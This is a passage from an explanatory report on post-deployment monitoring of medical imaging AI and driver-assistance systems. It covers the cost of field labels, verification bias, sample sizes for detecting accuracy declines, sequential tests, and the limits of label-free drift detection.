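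The EMM helps more with "bleed" answers when bleeds are rarer, because a larger share of those answers are then false. It improved their accuracy by a relative 4.7% at 30% prevalence and 38% at 5% prevalence. Based on the product's error rates, the 38% improvement is an increase from about 46% correct to about 63%. This would mostly save patients from false diagnoses. Fewer than 1% of answers led to an unnecessary review.

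The low-prevalence figures matter most for emergency departments. At the researchers' institution, 6.5% of emergency head scans showed a bleed in the second half of 2024, compared with 35% of scans from inpatients.

A hospital cannot justify skipping the radiologist just because all five networks in the EMM agree with "no bleed". In the test, 12% of those answers were wrong. At 5% prevalence, the error rate would be about 0.9%, still above the 0.5% threshold for a radiologist's reading in the earlier cost example. The missed bleeds in a routine emergency department may be easier or harder to detect than those in the test, so a hospital would need to measure its own error rate.

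It is also unclear how independent the networks are. The product's developer has not disclosed its training data, which may include the public scans used to train the EMM. If so, the product and the monitor could have learned some of the same mistakes. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), the EMM's developers also report that it performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. The monitor needs no labels for the scans it checks, but a hospital would need thousands of labelled scans to train one for another condition.

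### Breast screening with one reader or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which women's mammograms need two readers. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

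The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some were present at the screening but overlooked, and others grew afterward. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

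| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a reduction caused by the software. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the trial narrowly met that test. An interim analysis found that radiologists had 44% less screen reading to do.

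The rise in sensitivity, measured here as the share of all recorded cancers that screening detected, was statistically significant. It came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. With 338 cancers found and the comparison group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

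When the software makes a confident error and scores a cancer below 10, one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which used AI to score mammograms that two radiologists had already read, gives an idea of how often this might matter. Of 949 cancers found at screening, 69 scored below 10. Both radiologists had picked out 48 of these for further discussion, but only one had picked out the other 21. A single reader would presumably have missed about half of those 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found. MASAI's radiologists also saw the AI's markings on the images, which could have reduced the number missed.

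In the Norwegian data, the mammograms with the lowest score made up 22% of the sample. If nobody had read them, screening would have missed only three of the 949 cancers it found. They also contained 23 of the 305 interval cancers, which the two radiologists had not detected either. The sample included far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these proportions are more informative than the raw counts.

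A human reader examined every woman's mammograms in MASAI, and Gommers says the study does not support replacing radiologists. But Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received a CE mark in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without direct radiologist review. MASAI's results cannot be used as evidence for such a system.

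MASAI used a fixed rule to assign readers. A deferral rule can also be learned from cases where both the software and the clinicians have given an answer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built such a system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer for each past case. It learns at which scores the AI tends to be more reliable than the clinicians. For each new case, it then accepts the AI's answer or defers to the clinicians.

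On UK breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration while missing the same share of cancers. It would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Unlike MASAI, this was a calculation on past cases. The learned rule also depends on scores and errors remaining linked in the same way. If a new scanner caused the software to give low scores to cancers, CoDoC could accept those answers until someone supplied new labels.

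### When radiologists follow a wrong answer

A second reading catches fewer errors if the reader has already seen the software's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

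| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Each radiologist saw the correct and incorrect suggestions on different mammograms, so some of the gap in accuracy could arise because the mammograms with incorrect suggestions were harder to grade. That could hardly explain a drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists. But a wrong grade is often less serious than a missed cancer, because neighbouring grades can lead to similar follow-up.

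The MASAI radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the results may not apply to less experienced ones, according to ecancer. Based on the reader study, a hospital that relied on a single inexperienced reader for low-scoring mammograms might have little protection against the software's errors.

Showing uncertainty could make radiologists more careful. The EMM's developers write in their 2026 policy brief that clinicians are more likely to use an answer that comes with clear confidence information. This helps if high-confidence answers are usually right, but it would make a confident error more persuasive. In the 2025 survey experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 66% without AI to 56%. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model had deferred raised it to 64%, but restored less than half of the accuracy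 lost in treatment decisions. Because the experiment withheld the prediction, it does not show how radiologists would respond to a wrong prediction with a low confidence score. Researchers could test this by showing them the same images with and without the score and counting how many wrong answers they corrected.

### A network that recognised the hospital

Models sometimes make confident errors because they have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018) describes a well-known example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia,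 compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH.

A network could therefore do well by recognising where a film came from. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers measured performance at detecting pneumonia as the probability that a film with pneumonia receives a higher score than one without. A rule that scored every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without examining the lungs, achieved 86%. The network trained to detect pneumonia achieved 93% on new films from the same two institutions but only 82% on films from Indiana University.

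This kind of shortcut can make a model well calibrated at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Suppose the visible signs on an X-ray multiply the odds of pneumonia by ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability should then be about 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH. A network that recognises where the film came from can get both right. But if another hospital's films look like NIH films and its patients have pneumonia as often as Mount Sinai's, the network will give 11% when the correct figure is 84%, and will miss many cases of pneumonia with high confidence.

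Tests on held-out films from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there. Models trained on other hospitals' data, as in the EMM, are more likely to disagree than an ensemble trained on the same films. The most direct test is to check the model on labelled films from the new hospital before anyone relies on it.

### Whether patients benefit

Of the studies of chest X-rays, brain bleeds and breast screening described so far, only MASAI changed patients' care and then followed them to see which cancers appeared later. The silent trial shows how often software disagreed with radiologists on real films, but not what would have happened to patients whose disease the software missed. The EMM and CoDoC results show how many errors a system might prevent if people responded to it as assumed.

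A trial at five NHS hospitals tested whether moving chest X-rays that software flagged as abnormal to the front of the queue led to earlier lung cancer diagnoses. The software analysed 93,326 X-rays. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports a median time to diagnosis of 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Woznitza, one of the researchers, attributed this to delays after the X-ray was reported, such as the wait for a CT scan or a clinic appointment.

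When both the software and the radiologist initially missed the cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days. Their agreement gave no reason to look again. Some of these cancers may have been almost invisible on the first X-ray, so a better reader might not have avoided the whole delay.

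## What a label costs in the field and how many a monitor needs

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use to detect failure or decline. To measure accuracy directly, a hospital or carmaker needs field labels. A field label is the correct answer for one case the deployed system handled, as established by a stated reference standard. It has to address the same question as the model's output, and the person who supplies it should not know that output. For example, a head-scan tool is used to determine whether a scan shows a bleed. A diagnosis of bleeding two days later addresses a different question, because the bleed may have started after the scan.

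The table lists the usual sources of labels, roughly from cheapest to most expensive in each field. The delays are only a rough guide.

| Source | Extra cost per label | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Almost none, since a radiologist writes it anyway | Hours to days | The radiologist missed the finding or described it vaguely |
| Follow-up | Little, once the hospital can link its records | Months to years | A disease that began after the scan looks like a miss |
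| Fresh expert reading | About 5 to 22 minutes | Days to weeks | One reader's mistakes |
| Expert panel | Two or three readings, plus discussion | Weeks | Findings that every reader misses |
| Biopsy | A procedure with some risk to the patient | Days to weeks | The needle misses the tumour |
| Check of one driving image | About 25 seconds | Days to weeks | Misplaced boxes and missing objects |
| Review of a driving event | Minutes | Days to weeks | The car did not record the event |
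| Crash report | Hours to months of investigation | Days to months | The company never learns of the crash |

### Minutes and prices

Published prices for monitoring labels are hard to find, so the best guide is what researchers spend on training labels. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to adopt AI in healthcare, puts a radiologist's labeling time at 22 minutes per case for 835 training cases. At 44.61 Canadian dollars an hour, each label costs CAD 16.28, nearly two thirds of the estimated cost of preparing a case and training on it. That hourly rate is barely higher than the CAD 40.12 assumed for an IT technician and seems far too low for a radiologist. At CAD 200 an hour, the same label would cost about CAD 73.

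The time also depends on how detailed the label must be. A physician needs about five minutes to annotate one slice of a brain scan, according to *S-Chain* (2025). For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists recorded 7 to 12 minutes of audio per X-ray, explaining their full reasoning aloud. If a monitor only requires a label of normal or abnormal, labeling an X-ray should take less time.

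Some labels are a by-product of clinical work. At Mayo, specialists correct the outlines that some algorithms draw, and Cook and colleagues use the corrected outlines from three of these algorithms to study failures. The median turnaround for an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck was 19 minutes when specialists could start from its outline and 44 minutes when it failed and they had to start from scratch. Correcting an outline is therefore much faster than drawing an independent one, but a specialist who starts from a plausible wrong outline may leave the error in place.

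A hospital can also ask clinicians to rate the software's answers as they work. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that clinicians at one hospital submitted 638 ratings in the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, or about 49 a week. They approved 78% of the outputs they rated, but they rated only 15% of all outputs, and the rest may have been better or worse. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results in real time. A label budget is the number of labels that money, expert time and delay allow in a given period, and 50 a week seems realistic for one hospital.

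### When experts disagree

Two experts can give the same scan different labels. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *MammoExpert* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 among three radiologists who assessed mammograms. A panel settled disagreements in 6.8% of cases. However, the paper also states that the radiologists annotated separate cases, so it is unclear which cases the kappa comes from.

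Even rare disagreements between readers can matter when a monitor counts rare errors. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, two neuroradiologists initially disagreed on 21 of 814 head scans. The software missed 22 of the 255 bleeds, so using one reader's answers as the labels could have changed its measured sensitivity by several percentage points.

Routine reports contain more errors than a panel's labels. For *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, an expert panel reviewed 527 consecutive head scans and found 79 with a bleed. The original reports included 88% of these. The panel also counted old and very small bleeds, which a radiologist dealing with an emergency might not always mention.

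A panel needs far more expert time. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 chest specialists from four countries checked labels that a language model had extracted from reports. Three specialists reviewed each X-ray without seeing one another's answers, but they could see the model's labels. Since radiologists tend to follow suggestions, even wrong ones, three approvals are weaker evidence than three readings made without a suggestion.

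### Labels only for flagged patients

Verification bias arises when the software's answer affects which cases get a label. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening scans, the tool flagged 90 of 100 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, the hospital learns of only those 90 cancers, and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If three of the ten missed cancers cause symptoms within a year, the hospital learns of 93 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 97%.

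Re-reading only the scans on which the software and the report disagree causes a milder version of the same problem. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* used this method on 4,946 head scans. The report and the software both found a bleed on 205 scans and disagreed on 162. A neuroradiologist re-read those 162 and confirmed 62 bleeds, of which the software had missed 33 and the reports 29. The estimated miss rates were 12.4% for the software and 10.9% for the reports.

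Nobody re-read the scans that both the software and the radiologists had called negative. If the two missed bleeds independently, those scans should contain about five more (33 × 29 / 205). The true number is probably higher, since small bleeds are hard for both to detect.

Reviewing only flagged scans reveals even less about misses. Flanders and colleagues cite an evaluation of a bleed detector on 332,809 head scans, in which reviewers re-read 200 of the 13,569 scans it had flagged. The reviewers could estimate how many flags were right, but not how many bleeds the detector had missed on the other roughly 319,000 scans. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* by selecting head scans at random from 44 UK hospitals, whether or not the software had flagged them.

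### Reports written with the AI result in view

A radiologist's report is a poor check on software if the radiologist saw the software's answer before writing the report. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the software misses 15. Radiologists report all 85 bleeds that the software flagged. They would find 12 of the other 15 on their own, but they find only nine after seeing the software's negative result. Measured against these reports, the software's sensitivity is 85 out of 94, or 90%. A hospital that expected 90% would conclude that nothing was wrong, although the true figure is 85%.

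Radiologists in the study by Flanders and colleagues could see the detector's result while dictating their reports, and the researchers acknowledge the resulting bias. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools recommends that a qualified person periodically re-read a subset of cases without the tool. This removes the bias, but the hospital has to pay for each new reading.

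### Labels that language models extract from reports

Large language models can turn thousands of written reports into labels at little cost. Older programs did this with hand-written rules and got up to 10% of labels wrong, according to *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025).

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 findings. Radiologists labelled 100 reports by hand. Measured against the radiologists' labels, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 95.1%, compared with 93.8% for the dataset's existing labels and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. The F1 score combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual findings that were labelled.

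GPT-5.4 agreed with the existing labels on 99.6% of reports for hiatal hernia but only 79.4% for enlarged lymph nodes, partly because some reports mention small nodes without calling them abnormal. Radiologists reviewed 99 of the lymph-node disagreements in which only one label fitted the report, and chose GPT-5.4's label in 91. But they checked the labels only against the reports, so a finding the original radiologist missed on the scan still counted as absent.

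Flanders and colleagues used nine language models to check a commercial bleed detector on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the scan reports, mainly those where the language models disagreed with the detector. They set aside 14% as too vague or incomplete to label. On the rest, the best language model found 85% of the reported bleeds, and 78% of its positive labels were right. The model would probably do better on ordinary reports, because this sample concentrated on difficult ones. A common mistake was counting bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

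The detector's apparent performance also depended on which language models supplied the labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o's labels to the majority vote might think its detector had improved.

Small label errors can have a large effect when a disease is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect detector on 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 had the disease. If a language model labels all 1,000 correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill, the detector correctly leaves those 900 patients unflagged, but each counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity falls to 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. The paper's abstract gives the same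 figure for a language model that wrongly labels only 5% of healthy patients, but the correct figure is 69%.

At 1% prevalence, wrongly labelling 1% of healthy patients as diseased would make a perfect detector appear to miss about half of all cases. This error varies with prevalence, so it affects even a monitor that only looks for changes. If the language model wrongly labels 5% of healthy patients as diseased and prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the perfect detector's measured sensitivity drops from 69% to 51%.

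*Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) found that a commercial bleed detector performed worse in use than in its US regulatory clearance, which reported 93.6% sensitivity. The study's keywords include large language models, which suggests a language model supplied the labels. If so, label errors may explain part of the decline.

Researchers also differ in how they treat uncertain wording. Yamagishi and colleagues counted a "possible" finding as present, Flanders and colleagues excluded ambiguous reports, and *GreenRFM* (2026) kept uncertain findings as a separate category. Excluding ambiguous reports makes the labels cleaner but probably removes many of the cases that are hardest for the software.

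### Automatic labels for driving images

In driving, a detector often draws boxes around the objects in an image and a person then corrects the boxes. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this process with 120 people and images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The researchers relabelled the images to create a reference standard. They measured the overlap between two boxes as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

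| Source of the boxes | Average overlap with the reference |
|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% |
| Detector alone | 86.9% |
| Detector, corrected by people | 88.3% |
| Detector, corrected by people who saw its uncertainty | 89.0% |

So the automatic boxes were more accurate than the dataset's original labels. Checking an image took 26.7 seconds on average, or 24.8 seconds when colours showed which box edges the detector's estimates were uncertain for. Without the colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already accurate and leave the uncertain ones alone.

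Starting a monitor's labels from the deployed model's own boxes is risky, because any error the reviewer doesn't correct becomes part of the label and the model appears to have been right. Average overlap is also a poor guide to the most dangerous errors, because it can stay high even when one pedestrian has no box.

A person who spends 25 seconds on each image would need 250 hours to check one hour of video from a single camera recording ten frames a second. A carmaker therefore has to choose which moments to label, such as crashes, hard braking and driver takeovers.

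### Crashes the manufacturer does not know about

A carmaker can label a crash only if it knows the crash happened. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people in all. Ford learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, nearly two weeks later from an online forum. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, about a month later when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's cars send some driving data to the company, but not whether an airbag has deployed.

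The data stored in the cars were incomplete too. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer did not record the crash. In Philadelphia, it saved only the last two seconds before impact, with very low-resolution images. Even after a carmaker learns of a crash, it may not know what its perception software detected.

US manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford submitted 35, and nine other manufacturers submitted fewer than ten each. Yet in a study cited by the NTSB, 54% of 2023 model-year cars from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, had lane centring, a core part of a Level 2 system. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, so its high total may largely reflect better detection. The NTSB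 concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

Tesla's own records also have gaps. In the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined.

The missing crashes may include some of the most severe. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators warned that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a car uses to send data to its manufacturer. They wrote that this had reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes.

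### How many labels it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its cancer-screening tool's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of positive cases it needs is approximately

*n = [(1.645 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)]²*

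Here *p<sub>0</sub>* is the old sensitivity and *p<sub>1</sub>* the new one. The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 90% to 85%, *n* is about 250. Only patients with cancer count towards *n*, so at 1% prevalence the hospital would have to label about 25,000 randomly chosen scans.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Positive cases needed | Random scans at 1% prevalence | Weeks at 50 labels a week |
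|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 147,000 | 2,940 |
| 85% | 250 | 25,000 | 500 |
| 80% | 70 | 7,000 | 140 |
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 40 |

With 50 random labels a week, the hospital could detect a collapse to 70% within a year, but detecting a fall to 85% would take 25,000 labels and almost ten years. At the price in *FLARE*, those labels would cost about CAD 407,000 and take radiologists more than 9,000 hours. Higher prevalence greatly reduces the number needed. In the study of 4,946 emergency head scans, 5.4% showed a bleed, and at that rate the hospital would need about 4,600 scans, or 93 weeks of labels, to detect the same fall. A hospital can also reduce the number of labels it needs by not choosing scans purely at random.

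The figure of 250 assumes the hospital knows the old sensitivity was exactly 90%. If it has to estimate this from an earlier sample, it needs about 540 positive cases from each period. Dolin and colleagues propose a test with a tolerable margin, which also raises the number. With a margin of two percentage points, the hospital has to show that sensitivity is below 88%, not just 90%. Detecting a true sensitivity of 85% then takes about 775 positive cases.

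### Subgroups

A hospital that wants to detect the same fall separately in men and women on each of two scanners needs to find 250 cancers in each of four groups, which takes 100,000 random scans if the groups are equally large. If a group makes up only 5% of patients, finding 250 cancers in it takes 500,000 random scans.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Reducing the rate to 0.5% per group lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of positive cases needed in each group from 250 to about 460.

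Looking only at the average can still be a mistake. Suppose sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% on a new scanner that handles a tenth of the cancers. Overall sensitivity falls by only three points, and the hospital would need about 670 cancers to detect the change. If it checked the new scanner separately, it would need only about 13 cancers from that scanner, or about 130 in a random sample from all scanners.

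### What zero errors can show

An audit that finds no errors sets only an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*. The highest rate that has at least a 5% chance of producing no errors is about *3/n*. If an audit finds no errors in 3,000 cases, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single error would raise this limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

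Only cases in which the error could have happened count toward the sample. In 3,000 screening scans at 1% prevalence, only about 30 patients have cancer. Even if the tool misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The hospital using the earlier head-scan software wanted fewer than 0.5% of cleared scans to have a bleed. To show this, it would need to re-read about 600 randomly chosen cleared scans and find no bleeds.

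### Sequential tests

The test with 250 cancers gives a single result after ten years. The hospital would rather check the results as they arrive, but if it repeated an ordinary test every week, it would get far more false alarms than the intended 5%. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits for normal variation and treats results outside them as a possible fault.

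One such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for small, gradual changes, though in image data and not in accuracy. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a hospital could use this simple version:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Add 7 for every cancer the software missed and subtract 1 for every cancer it detected, but never go below 0.
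3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The weights reflect how much more or less likely each result becomes when sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. A miss becomes 1.5 times as likely and a detection only slightly less likely, so a miss counts about seven times as much as a detection. On average, the score falls by 0.2 per cancer at 90% sensitivity and rises by 0.2 at 85%.

The next table shows average results for three thresholds, calculated for a hospital that labels 50 random cases a week and finds 26 cancers a year among them.

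| Threshold | Time between false alarms at 90% | Time until an alarm at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 cancers (5 years) | 48 cancers (2 years) |
| 35 | 540 cancers (21 years) | 108 cancers (4 years) |
| 50 | 1,670 cancers (64 years) | 176 cancers (7 years) |

With a threshold of 35, the hospital would detect the fall after four years on average instead of ten. It would detect a collapse to 70% after about 25 cancers, or one year. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, each of which might lead the hospital to suspend a tool that works. If the hospital relies on two years of follow-up to find missed cancers, every alarm comes two years later.

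### Evidence from miles driven

The same arithmetic applies to cars, with miles in place of scans and crashes in place of errors. In 2016, the research institute RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. By the *3/n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than that.

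Even if a fleet drove 200 million miles without a death, roughly Waymo's driverless total, that would show only that its death rate was below about 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit still above the human rate. If a fleet's true death rate were half the human rate, it would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes was based on two crashes by its cars, compared with 40 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 82% to 99%, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The main doubt would be whether the human figure came from similar roads and counted the same kinds of crash.

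The senators' letter to NHTSA shows how much these choices can matter. Drawing partly on a Reuters investigation, the senators allege that Tesla compared FSD crashes in which an airbag deployed with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. The federal count includes many milder crashes, which makes human drivers look worse. The senators also object that Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's statistics therefore leave out a crash if the driver took over from FSD ten seconds before impact.

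Tesla's figures measure the software and a supervising driver together, so they would not be evidence about driverless cars even if the comparison were fair. Outsiders cannot calculate better rates from NHTSA's crash reports because the agency does not require manufacturers to report the number of miles driven.

A fleet's total mileage also combines results from different software versions. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs more than a year to reach 275 million, and the company may update its software several times before then.

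## What can be monitored without labels

A hospital that can afford 50 labels a week may run its software on thousands of scans in that time. Each run produces an answer and often a confidence score, which a computer can analyse along with the image at almost no cost. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works on monitoring. They note that changes in inputs and predictions serve as proxies for accuracy because labels are often unavailable. These proxies can reveal real problems, but unlabelled images alone cannot establish how accurate a model is, however many there are.

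### Identical images, different answers

Suppose hospitals A and B run the same bleed detector on the same mix of head-scan images. In every 1,000 scans, 100 have a small bright spot, and the detector outputs "no bleed" with 97% confidence for each of them. Hospital A treats mostly older patients, and all its spots are harmless calcium deposits. Hospital B treats many accident victims, and 40 of its spots are bleeds. A monitor without labels has only the images and the detector's outputs, which are the same at both hospitals. It must therefore give the same reading at both, although the detector misses 40 more bleeds per 1,000 scans at B. A million more unlabelled scans would only give a more precise estimate of how common the spots are.

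*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if a further assumption fixes *p(y | x)*, the probability of each answer for a given image.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that playing safe leads to unnecessary checks. Software that outputs sets of possible answers could include "bleed" for every bright spot. That would protect patients at hospital B, but radiologists at hospital A would check 100 scans per 1,000 unnecessarily. Any rule that has to work at both hospitals without labels has a drawback of this kind. The proof covers the worst case, and Han and colleagues do not claim that label-free methods fail under every shift.

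A monitor can give a definite answer only under an assumption about how new cases differ from old ones, and different assumptions can lead to different answers. Suppose a pneumonia tool flags every hazy chest X-ray. On 1,000 labelled X-rays, it flags 170, of which 80 show pneumonia, and misses 20 other pneumonia cases, so its error rate is 11%. In January it flags 31% of X-rays instead of 17%.

If flu has made pneumonia more common without changing how it looks, the tool still catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. A flag rate of 31% then means 30% of patients have pneumonia, and the error rate is 13%. If instead hazy X-rays have become more common, but each one is as likely to show pneumonia as before, 53% of the flags are still wrong and the error rate is 18%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions.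 The hospital would need outside knowledge, such as local flu figures, to choose between them.

The three main families of label-free methods each add an assumption of their own.

| Method | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Tests for changed inputs | The right answer for a given image stays the same, so accuracy falls only if the images change |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | Confident errors and hesitant correct answers stay in balance |
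| Disagreement between models | The right answer for a given image stays the same, and models disagree more where accuracy falls |

### Tests for changed inputs

An input test checks whether recent images could plausibly come from the same source as earlier ones. A typical test has four steps:

1. The hospital sets aside a reference sample of images from a period when it knew the tool worked.
2. Software turns each old and new image into numbers, such as its brightness, its slice thickness or a network's feature vector.
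3. It calculates how far apart the two samples are.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain. One way to find out is to shuffle the old and new images together many times, split them at random and see how large the distance usually is.

Dolin and colleagues list 11 statistical tests for such comparisons. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, handles one number at a time. For every possible value, it compares the share of old and new images below that value and reports the largest gap. With 400 images in each sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, a gap of about 10 percentage points triggers an alarm. With 8,000 in each, about 2 points is enough. A busy hospital will therefore get alarms about differences far too small to matter, such as a slight rise in the average age of its patients. Tests on whole feature vectors, which have many dimensions, may instead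 fail to detect a real change.

A large change in the images need not hurt accuracy. If a hospital starts to scan more young patients, whose images happen to be easier to read, the test will raise an alarm even though the error rate falls. Accuracy drops only if the new images include more of the kinds the tool gets wrong. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a separate test, which needs labels, to detect a loss of accuracy.

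They also warn that input tests assume the right answer for a given image has stayed the same, which a hospital usually cannot verify. A hospital that paid for labels only after an input test raised an alarm would miss a change in the right answers caused by a new guideline, because the images would look the same.

### Accuracy estimated from confidence

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a hospital could estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence scores. This estimate is badly wrong when a model is confident about unfamiliar inputs, as in the first-person video test by Gaus and colleagues. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites earlier work in which confidence-based accuracy estimates became less reliable under natural distribution shifts.

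Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, which counts low scores instead of averaging all of them:

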